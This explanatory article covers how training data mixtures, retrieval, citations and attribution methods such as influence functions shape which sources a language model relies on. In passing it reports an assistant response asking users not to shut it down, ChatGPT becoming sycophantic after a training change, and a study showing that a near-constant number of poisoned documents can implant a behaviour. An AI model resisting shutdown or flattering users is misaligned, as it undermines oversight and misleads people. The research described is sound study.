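# Why developers cannot fully explain how large language models select and weight their sources

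## What does it mean for a language model to select and weight sources?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When people ask them factual questions, the answers depend on texts that other people wrote, such as encyclopaedia articles, newspaper reports, forum posts and scientific papers. The companies that build these systems decide which texts a model learns from and which search engine it can use, but they cannot fully explain why a given answer relies on one text and not another.

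Texts influence a language model's answer at several separate points, some of them months before anyone asks the question, and a text's "weight" means something different at each. The words "selecting" and "weighting" are convenient, but they make the process sound tidier than it is, because no part of the model holds a list of sources with a score for each.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models calculate with numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The model uses these numbers and its parameters, which are billions of adjustable values, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research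 centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*. A model that completes the sentence correctly has in effect answered a question.

The parameters begin as random numbers. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, the training corpus, and predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this happens trillions of times. The procedure rewards only a match with the text. According to Raschka's *Next Token Prediction*, it supplies no direct label for factual correctness, so a page with a wrong date shapes the parameters in the same way as a page with the right one.

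After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example conversations and use an algorithm, guided by human ratings of its answers, to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. These added goals change the model's behaviour broadly and, as CSET notes in a later explainer, sometimes introduce new quirks.

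After training, a model's parameters stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations, the numbers its internal components compute as they process an input, change each time. The input, called the context, includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has added. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each token draw on other tokens in the context, so a date on a retrieved page can affect a sentence written much later. Retrieval adds such pages to the context by searching an index or the web. Without it, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its parameters alone.

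### One question, four places where sources enter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a minor bridge opened. The local newspaper gives 1931, but an encyclopaedia gives 1932.

Both texts first had a chance to influence the model when the developer assembled the training corpus. Most companies say little about this step, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which general web pages supply 76.1% and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Weight here means a sampling share, the fraction of training that a kind of text takes up.

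Even this simplest sort of weight needs care, because developers also decide how often to repeat a text. The Olmo team had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and drew 152 billion from them, so the average page went through training more than four times. They drew only 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, leaving out about a third. In a later stage of 100 billion tokens, 3% were synthetic questions and answers made from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's 1932 could therefore carry more weight than the figure of 0.04% suggests, and the model could learn it from text that no Wikipedia editor wrote.

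Training on the newspaper article changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts rather than storing the text for later use, and every text that follows changes the same parameters again. What the model retains depends heavily on repetition. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models (2025)* describes how training reinforces frequent information, while a model may learn rare information only in part or not at all. Thousands of pages repeat the year for a famous bridge, but perhaps only five give it for this one, and the model may produce a plausible year that none of the five contains. At this second place, a text's weight means how different the parameters and the answer would be if the text had been missing from the corpus. Researchers estimate this with methods called training data attribution, rather than reading it directly from the finished model.

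If the chatbot can search the web, sources enter a third time. Google documents the sequence for its Gemini models. The model first determines whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more queries, the search engine runs them, and the model composes a response from the results. At this stage, a source's weight is its search rank, or simply whether the page gets into the context at all. The wording of the query affects which sources come up. A query that includes the word "inauguration" may bring up the newspaper's report of the ceremony, and one about the bridge's history may bring up the encyclopaedia. Google's sample response gives the developer who built the application the queries and the addresses of the cited pages, but it doesn't list the pages that the search returned and the answer didn't cite.

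With both pages in the context, the model writes its answer, and each page pushes the probabilities of the tokens "1931" and "1932" up or down. Whatever the parameters hold about the bridge pushes too. Weight at this fourth place is an effect on output probabilities. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of methods for tracing model output, put this into a notation that covers the training corpus as well. In slightly shortened form, they write the probability of an answer as

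P(y | x, E, T, θ)

where y is the answer, x the question, E the retrieved documents, T the training data and θ the parameters. A source's influence is then the sensitivity of that probability to a change in the source, whether the source is one page in E or one group of documents in T.

The same definition applies to both cases, but it is much easier to test a retrieved page than a training document. An engineer can delete the page and run the question again in seconds. To test a training document as directly, the developer would have to retrain the model without it. The definition also has a weakness in both cases. If two retrieved pages give 1932 and either would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing, so each gets a weight near zero even though together they determined the answer.

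A text can therefore have a lot of weight in one sense and very little in another. The encyclopaedia may come first in the search results even though it makes up a tiny share of the corpus. The top result may also have no effect on the answer, because the parameters alone already made "1932" nearly certain.

The citations in a model's answer may not show how it selected and weighted its sources, though many readers assume they do. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write the answer and citations together from systems that draft the answer first and then attach or check citations. One of its tests gave the second type of system a finished statement and had it find a source. A source found that way may well support the statement, but it cannot have produced it. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18%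 of the methods that rely on external evidence look for it only after the model has written its response.

Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from a citation. Silvello (2026) observes in *Data Citation for Large Language Models* that research on the subject treats citation as a means of verification, whereas scholarly citation also gives credit and records where something came from (its provenance). A tourist who wants to check the year can use any reliable page that confirms it, but the newspaper can't learn from such a page whether its archive supplied the answer.

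### Policy, regularity and mechanism

Someone who asks why the chatbot answered "1932" could reasonably want any of three things. Much confusion about whether developers can explain their models comes from mixing these up.

One is the policy, which is what the developer chose, including the data mixture, the search engine, the instructions in the context and any written statement of how the model should behave. Developers can explain the policy completely if they wish, since they made it, but the model may not conform to it. *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, but concedes at the outset that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

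Another meaning is a behavioural regularity, or what the model tends to do across many cases. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with correct or wrong statements attributed to the user, a document or both. They then calculated how much each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the odds on common-sense questions were about 70 times higher when the model had also been right unaided. A correct statement from a document multiplied the odds by 10.5, and one from the user by 7.9. Documents outweighed users in 72% of all pairings of model and question set.

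These measurements of weight hold for averages, but they vary with the subject. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, before post-training, the model's own knowledge accounted for 52% of the measured influence on common-sense questions and 7% on school mathematics. So the figures do not describe a fixed setting that one could look up and apply to the bridge. They also do not show what causes the weighting. Li and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the preference for documents, and they suggest that its objectives may favour authoritative sources, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

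One might also want the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that caused this answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanistic explanation shows how a phenomenon arises from organised causal interactions among parts, whereas a description of regularities states only that it does arise. Someone who knows which components carried the year from the encyclopaedia page into the answer also knows where to intervene, and can predict what would happen if the page were worded differently.

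A developer can learn a lot about why a model has a habit without knowing the internal steps that produce it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had started mentioning goblins. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then found that a reward meant to encourage this personality had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It removed the reward and filtered the training data. This is a useful causal explanation that links a choice in training to a habit in the finished model. However, it leaves out the internal steps and cannot explain why a goblin appeared in one answer and not in the next. That limits its use for questions about sources, which are very often about one particular answer.

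### Why the parameters on file are not an explanation

Developers cannot fully explain how a model selects and weights sources, even though they have every parameter and can record every activation while the model answers. For Olmo 3, outsiders can download the parameters and training data too, so secrecy is not the obstacle.

Part of the difficulty is that a model's parameters are the sum of all the adjustments made during training. It is impossible to tell from that sum which document contributed what, just as it is impossible to tell from a bank balance who paid in. Scale adds to the difficulty. A model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly 60 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes. Even with a complete and accurate printout of those operations, nobody could tell whether a particular source mattered.

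Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this point using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level is the goal of a process, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps that achieve it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the steps. They argue that we know essentially everything about the implementation of neural networks but lack the algorithm. In the bridge case, the model might copy the year nearest to the word "opened" on the first page, or it might produce a year from its parameters and then confirm it against the pages. Both procedures produce "1932" through the same sort of arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to reproduce the model's output and to have intermediate stages that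 match the model's activations.

To find the algorithm, researchers have to divide the network into parts that do recognisable jobs. Williams and colleagues note that individual neurons and parameters often do not have a meaningful role, so researchers look for patterns spread across many of them, called features, and for the circuits that connect these features. Experiments on the parts can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so the part could look irrelevant when it was not.

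Researchers also disagree about what would count as a full explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which research can approach, but they only conjecture that humans could understand it. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and there may likewise be several sound explanations of the same answer from a model. If Williams and colleagues are right, what counts as a full explanation of why the chatbot relied on the encyclopaedia depends on why someone wants it. An engineer who wants to correct the date may need a different account of the computation from a newspaper that wants credit for it.

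## What do developers decide about sources, and what do those decisions leave open?

Before anyone asks a model about the bridge, its developer has decided where to collect text, what to discard, how often to repeat the rest and which answers to reward. For Olmo 3, outsiders can follow most of these decisions with figures. The decisions give a developer a great deal of control over the kinds of text a model learns from, but much less over what it learns from any one page.

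### Collecting and cleaning the text

For web pages, the Olmo team started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. It collected academic papers with its own crawler, which followed websites' rules for automated visitors and, as Ettinger and colleagues state, did not bypass paywalls. Its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. If an editor corrected the bridge's opening date that summer, the model could learn the correction only from other pages. Companies with larger budgets also license text. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) puts Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google at a reported $60 million to $70 million each.

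Filters reduced the 252.6 billion documents in the snapshots to 38.8 billion. They removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and any page that a language detector did not classify as English. None of these rules concerns accuracy. If the only detailed history of a Welsh bridge is in Welsh, the language filter would remove it.

Next the team removed duplicates. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, and removing them left 12.8 billion. The team then looked for near-identical pages and kept only the most recently crawled version of each. Finally, it cut long passages that recurred across pages, such as standard headers and footers. After these steps, 9.7 billion documents remained.

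Removing duplicates affects a source's weight, because models retain repeated statements better. If ten websites had copied the newspaper's article about the bridge, the Olmo pipeline would have kept one copy. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they discard it so that they can decide for themselves what to repeat. However, the procedure compares only wording. If ten writers had taken the date 1932 from the encyclopaedia and reported it in their own words, all ten pages would stay, and the date would appear ten times in the training data.

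### Quality scores and data mixtures

The team then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. The score comes from a small program trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from a collection of mostly conversations with AI assistants and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It therefore measures how closely a page resembles a helpful explanation, so a fluent page with the wrong date could easily score higher than a terse council record with the right one.

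Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% are dropped and the model trains on the top 5% seven times. Only 3.15 billion of the 252.6 billion documents in the original snapshots, or about 1.2%, contributed to the main training mix, though many of the others were copies.

Developers must also choose the data mixture, the share of training that each topic and source receives. Many still do this by hand or by trial and error. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the more systematic method behind Olmo 3. Engineers train many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and test them all. They then fit a formula that predicts the test results from the mixture, and search for the mixture with the best predicted average result. The Olmo team's rule of thumb was five tiny models per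 group of text, or about 120 models of 30 million parameters each for 24 web topics.

In simplified form, the task is to choose shares p₁, …, pₘ that add up to 1 and minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(p₁, …, pₘ), subject to pⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ / R for every source j

where fᵢ is the predicted error on test i of n, based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the length of training in tokens, and k is the most times that any source may repeat. The Olmo team set k at roughly four to seven, because further repetition brings rapidly diminishing returns. This cap matters a lot for small sources. Even with k at 7, Wikipedia and Wikibooks could have taken up at most 7 × 3.69 billion / 5.93 trillion, or about 0.4%, of the main training mix, however much they helped on the tests.

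The method predicts average performance well. Chen and colleagues compared tiny models with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. When the tiny models had at least 15 million parameters, the mixtures ranked in nearly the same order at both sizes, with a rank correlation above 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a trial with 64 groups of text, the best tuned mixture improved test results by about 12% over a mixture that weighted each group by its size, and it matched that mixture's final performance in a third of the training steps.

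Developers therefore have real control over a model's average performance, but less over each separate ability. When the Olmo team tuned the mixture of web topics, which sharply raised the share of science and software, the model did slightly worse on 13 of 54 tests. The team can often explain a topic's share only by saying that it gave the best predicted results on the tests they had chosen. Developers thus choose sources indirectly when they choose tests. The same procedure produced different mixtures when the team used tests that stressed coding, mathematics or question answering instead.

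### Wikipedia in GPT-3: a worked example

OpenAI published the full mixture for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), so readers can work out what such a figure determines. The shares of available text in this table follow from the published token counts.

| Dataset | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
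| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (selected web pages) | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Training ran for 300 billion tokens. If OpenAI had sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, Wikipedia would have supplied 0.6% of them, or 1.8 billion tokens, and the model would have seen little more than half of Wikipedia's text. OpenAI raised the share to 3%, or 9 billion tokens, which is three passes through the whole text. The published figure is 3.4 passes; the difference arises because the shares in the table are rounded. OpenAI raised the share because it judged Wikipedia to be better text than the average web page. It accepted a small amount of overfitting, in which a model learns the particular wording of its training text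 at the expense of more general patterns.

These numbers show how often GPT-3 processed Wikipedia, but not how much any answer depends on it. The 3% is an average over all of training. For a question about a medieval battle, Wikipedia may have supplied most of the relevant text, and for a question about a programming error almost none. Pages in the other 97% also repeat much of what Wikipedia contains. If GPT-3 gave the right year for a famous bridge, developers could not tell from the mixture whether it would have done so without Wikipedia.

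A source's percentage of the training mixture doesn't reliably show how much of it a model was trained on unless the length of training is also known. For Olmo 3, a 3% share would have meant 178 billion tokens, or 48 passes through its Wikipedia and Wikibooks text. The team actually gave these sources 0.04%, almost exactly their share of the available pool. Olmo 3's main training stage therefore lacks the preference for Wikipedia that OpenAI built into GPT-3's mixture.

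Even when developers publish the mixture, the training data may not be what they intended. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in place. By the time OpenAI discovered this, retraining the model would have cost too much.

A model may recall almost nothing from a text even after processing it many times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the details, even after processing each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve once the share passed roughly 30%.

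Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever reduces prediction errors most, and when a fact makes up too small a share of the text, using the capacity for something else reduces errors more. When they discarded some of the biographies at random, each remaining person came up more often and the model memorised more people in total, which supports this explanation. Leaving out part of a source can therefore increase how much a model learns from it.

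The threshold falls as models grow, so the 30% figure does not apply to a large commercial model. The same text in the same mixture can therefore leave a clear trace in a large model and almost none in a smaller one. For this reason, Gu and colleagues warn that small trial models may be a poor guide to what a larger model will learn from a small dataset. This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because they used trial models to predict only an average over 52 tests.

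A very small share of the training corpus can also have a large effect. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that nearly the same number of documents was enough to implant a behaviour in models of different sizes, whatever share of the corpus those documents made up (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

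### The later stages of training

Ettinger and colleagues save small but valuable sources for a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, which they call midtraining, because these sources would have little effect if mixed among trillions of other tokens.

Before adding a dataset, the team usually measured its effect by continuing to train a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the dataset and 5 billion from the web, then comparing the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens from the web alone. CraneMath, a dataset of rewritten mathematical web pages, raised the model's score on a test of school-level word problems by 27.4 points over its score before this extra training. Such a trial comes close to directly measuring a whole dataset's influence, though on test scores rather than on single answers. The team ran 80 of these trials for mathematics alone, but nobody could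 run one for each of the 3.87 billion documents in the main mix.

Even the team's public list of midtraining sources doesn't fully show where the text came from. About 57% of the tokens come from datasets that the team labels synthetic, meaning language models wrote or rewrote much of the text. Questions and answers made from Reddit posts supplied 5.9% of midtraining, nearly twice as much as those made from Wikipedia. The team produced CraneMath by having Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite web pages. Anyone can look up the original pages, but Alibaba has not released Qwen3's training data, so nobody outside the company can search it for the origin of anything Qwen3 added or changed.

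Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and relies more on explicit judgements. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers learned first from example answers, then from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally from rewards for its own attempts. A program can check whether a mathematical result is right, but there is often no such check for open conversation, so a grader has to judge the answer as a whole. If graders prefer answers that rely on official-sounding pages, the model can learn that preference even if nobody wrote it down as a rule.

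CSET describes a similar case, in which a system for reading chest X-rays learned to predict a patient's risk of disease from watermarks identifying the hospital the image came from. The system relied on the watermarks because they helped it predict the right label in the training data, not because its developers had decided that some hospitals should count for more.

Developers can often correct such side effects once they notice them. In April 2025, changes to ChatGPT's post-training made it more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI returned to an earlier version and revised the training goal.

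### What closed developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, using 100 questions, 20 of them about data. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new and stricter questions, but training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The questions covered only the five most important sources for each way of acquiring data, not complete lists.

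IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose a great deal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belonged to a middle group that averaged 36. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models yet averaged 30, so releasing a model's parameters does not imply openness about its sources.

Outsiders have sometimes had to infer a mixture from indirect evidence. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, which OpenAI does publish. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by merging the most frequent combinations of characters first, so the order of the merges is evidence of what text they used. The study estimated from this order that 39% of GPT-4o's training text was not in English, compared with 3.2% for the earlier GPT-3.5. The method's weakness is that a company may build its tokenizer from different text than it uses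 to train the model.

Outsiders can count the tokens in an open corpus themselves. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents a set of experimental language models, reports 6.35 trillion tokens after processing Olmo 3's corpus with a different tokenizer. It also reports that the web data marks repeated passages for removal, but the documentation doesn't specify how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. These passages affect 14.3% of the documents but only 1.63% of the text. California and the European Union now require developers to summarise their training data, but Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) argues that such summaries don't reveal the practices and reasons behind a dataset.

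Some data is available only to its buyer. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that had shut down in May. Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, reports that Google planned to use the records to improve its AI models. The records include about 100 million emails, 500 million workplace chat messages and 30 million lines of code. Perrigo (2026), in *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline's Data*, links the purchase to AI companies' ambition to automate office work.

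The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google on privacy grounds. It dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical and disciplinary records, remove identifying details and let an independent assessor review the result. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

Klonick and DiResta worry more about how such data is selected than about privacy. They argue that no functioning company would hand over 100 million internal emails, so models may learn how businesses work mainly from businesses that failed. Their argument so far rests on a single sale, and they concede that they do not know how Google would weight the material. Google could test how the records affect average performance, as the Olmo team does with a new dataset, but outsiders could not repeat the test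 without the records. Even Google's result would be an average over many tasks, so it could not show whether the model's advice on staffing an airport came from Spirit's emails or from a textbook.

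## Can an answer be traced back to the training documents behind it?

Tracing one answer requires a finer test than comparing average scores. Suppose the chatbot answers "1932" without searching the web, so that the date comes from its parameters alone. The weight of the encyclopaedia's page in this answer is then the difference that leaving it out of training would make:

P(1932 | training on everything) − P(1932 | training on everything except the page)

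Researchers call the direct test of this difference leave-one-out retraining, and most attribution methods try to estimate its result without running it.

Nobody can test every document in a corpus by retraining the model without it, because each of the billions of documents would need its own training run. A check that needs less computation is to train models on random subsets of the data and measure how well an attribution method predicts the differences between the models. Even this takes hundreds of training runs, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods.

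Even with unlimited money, the test would not be simple, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Each run starts from random numbers and may process the texts in a different order. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this randomness. If the probability of "1932" varied between 0.90 and 0.97 from run to run, a drop of 0.01 after removing a page would not show that the page had any effect. The developer would have to compare the average of many runs with the page to the average of many runs without it.

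### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate a training document's effect using a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

Training searches for the parameters θ that make the average prediction error as small as possible. With N documents and an error of L(zᵢ, θ) on document zᵢ, that average is

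J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The best parameters, written θ*, are the ones that minimize J. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes as each parameter changes, and it is zero at θ*.

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. Training would minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, and the best parameters would move by some small amount Δ. At the new minimum the slopes must again cancel out:

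∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the slopes of J change roughly in proportion to the movement, so ∇J(θ* + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, which records how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Ignoring the tiny products of ε and Δ leaves

HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The parameters thus move by minus the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient, scaled by ε. To find the effect on the answer, let f be the logarithm of the probability of "1932". Multiplying each parameter's movement by the slope of f for that parameter, and adding up the results, gives

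change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of the document, and −1/N to removing it.

A model with one parameter shows that the formula works. Suppose the model makes a single guess for 100 numbers, and its error on each is half the squared difference between the guess and the number. The best guess is the mean of the numbers, say 5, and H equals 1. If one of the numbers is 25, its gradient is 5 − 25 = −20, so the formula predicts that adding a second copy of it to the data will raise the guess by 20/100 = 0.20. The true increase is 20/101, or about 0.198.

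In a language model, the Hessian describes how much error on the rest of the corpus grows when the parameters change. The more a small change to a parameter would raise that error, the less a single document can move the parameter. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse Hessian accounts for this and gives the size of the document's effect on the parameters.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. That table would be too large to store, let alone invert. The crudest shortcut leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly, which assumes that every parameter moves equally easily. Grosse and colleagues used a more careful approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables.

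The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, which is rarely true of a language model. Developers stop training earlier, and many different parameter settings fit the text about equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace it with a table that is easier to work with and add a small constant (damping). The formula then estimates something different, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit document z slightly better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this kind of adjustment, not against retraining, and they leave open how well it represents what happens in training.

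### What influence functions found in a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each response they studied, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They left out post-training and looked at only some of the parameters in each layer.

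In one response, an assistant asked its users not to shut it down. For the smallest model, the highest-scoring passages only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal talks to a crew that is about to leave. So larger models seem to draw on texts with related ideas, even when the wording differs, which makes it harder for a reader to recognise a source.

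A small share of the training passages accounted for much of the influence on a response, but each passage had little effect on its own. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the response. Grosse and colleagues also plotted the largest model's influence scores for eight responses. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would make the whole response about 1.1 times as likely. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the research, concludes that the model does not appear to recite individual training examples. Responses like these have no single source document.

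A passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. "The bridge opened in 1932" might therefore help a model complete a sentence about the bridge's opening, while "1932 was the year the bridge opened" might barely help, even though both state the same fact.

### Ten documents that agree

Suppose ten pages give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, each worded differently enough that duplicate filters keep them all. In this invented example, a model trained on all ten gives "1932" a probability of 0.95. If the developer removes any one page and retrains the model, the probability is still 0.95, because nine pages are enough. If the developer removes all ten and retrains, the probability falls to 0.05.

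Leave-one-out retraining gives each of the ten pages a score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the scores add up to zero, even though the pages together raised the probability by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A perfect influence function would do no better, because it estimates the effect of the same small change.

One option is to divide the 0.90 equally among the ten pages, which gives each 0.09. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that some attribution researchers use, gives the same figure. It is the average amount by which a document raises the probability when the documents are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The ten pages are interchangeable, so their averages must be equal.

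But 0.09 does not measure what any single page did. Each page would get 0.09 whether the model could learn the date from any one of the pages or needed at least five of them.

The equal split is only one convention for sharing credit, and others fit the facts equally well. If nine of the writers took the date from the encyclopaedia, someone could reasonably give the encyclopaedia the whole 0.90. A local historian who found the date in the council's archive might also expect more credit than a website that paraphrased her. No retraining experiment can settle this dispute, because the model would have learned the date from the other pages anyway.

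Scores can also add up to too much. Suppose no page states the year the bridge opened, but one page says it opened on the day of a royal visit and another dates the visit to 1932. If the model needs both pages, removing either lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Each page then scores 0.90, for a total of 1.80.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one reason attribution performs worse. If ten pages repeat the same information, a developer could measure their joint effect by removing them all at once, but would first have to know which pages belong together. Ten documents form 1,023 possible groups, and the number roughly doubles with each additional document.

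### How accurate are the estimates?

Several teams have tested whether attribution methods find the documents they should. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached the most negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They further trained two chat models with 7 billion parameters on small sets of harmful and harmless examples. The models' compliance with harmful requests rose from less than 1% to about 90%. Training on harmless examples alone barely raised compliance, so the harmful ones were evidently responsible.

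Li, Zhao and colleagues then took harmful responses and checked whether influence functions ranked a harmful training example first. When half of the examples were harmful, three versions of the method succeeded in 92.5% to 95% of cases for Meta's Llama 2. When only 20 of 250 were harmful, the same versions succeeded in 0.1% to 7.3%. A much simpler method, which finds training examples that produce similar activations in the model, succeeded in 97.7%.

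There are three proposed explanations for why influence functions can fail on large language models. First, damping can overwhelm the rest of the Hessian in a large model, so methods that use the Hessian do little more than compare gradients. Second, the gradients are unstable when training has not converged. Third, changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful training moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but only harmful training made it comply with harmful requests.

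The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks. It compares only how far the parameters moved, whereas the influence formula also accounts for how each movement affects the output. The experiment also did not include EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. Still, the methods did worst when the documents that mattered were rare, which is a serious concern for anyone looking for a few important documents in a large corpus.

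Jiao and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. In one test, each method had to find the training documents that supported a factual statement. Earlier tests had favoured word matching because the supporting documents shared many words with the statement. Jiao and colleagues therefore changed names in the documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, to reduce the overlap. This table gives the share of supporting documents that each method placed among its top 50.

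| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similar activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Similar gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | too expensive to run |

Comparing gradients worked best of these four methods for all three models, but its lead over comparing activations almost disappeared for the largest model. Even in the best result in the table, more than a third of the supporting documents ranked outside the top 50. No method came first on every task in the benchmark. When Jiao and colleagues used attribution to choose pretraining data, comparing gradients led to the same average score as word matching, 50.26, but took 11 times as much computation.

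Another of their tests shows how easily style misleads these methods. The task was to find a few unsafe examples among thousands of harmless ones. Comparing activations in the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.585 when the team added conversations in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request, because the refusals resembled the unsafe examples. The methods could make a similar mistake with the bridge, since an article that corrects a wrong date may look very much like one that states it.

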